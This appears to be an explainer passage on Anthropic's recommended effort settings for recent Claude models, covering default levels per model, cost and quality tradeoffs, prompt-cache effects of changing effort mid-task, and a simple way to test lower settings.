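Anthropic now recommends starting at lower effort levels than it used to. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it told customers to start coding work at extra high effort. Anthropic now sets Claude Opus 5.5 to medium by default, suggests medium for well-specified coding tasks on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and recommends high for Claude Fable 5.2. It advises customers to go above high on these newer models only where their own tests show a gain, and to repeat those tests for each new model.

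Martin warns that when the effort level is too high, Claude keeps deliberating after there is no more evidence to find, and that when it is too low, Claude skips checks and produces an answer that looks finished but rests on partial information. Switching to a newer model at low effort can also save money. On the coding benchmark CursorBench, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Claude Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, and it would have cost about 40 percent less even at the older model's prices.

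Changing the effort level mid-task can cancel the savings, because it invalidates the prompt cache on many models. In the example with 28 calls, the last prompt has 59,000 tokens. Reading it costs as much as 8,200 ordinary tokens with a working cache, and as much as 74,000 after a change that breaks the cache. With Anthropic's newest models, developers can change effort between messages without losing the cache, which makes it cheaper to vary effort during a task.

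For people without a test suite, Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* suggests running three types of familiar task at the default effort level and again one level lower, then comparing the time taken, the completeness of the results and the amount of revision they need. A few such runs can reveal a large difference in cost, but they cannot detect a drop of a few percentage points in the success rate, because that rate varies too much between identical runs.
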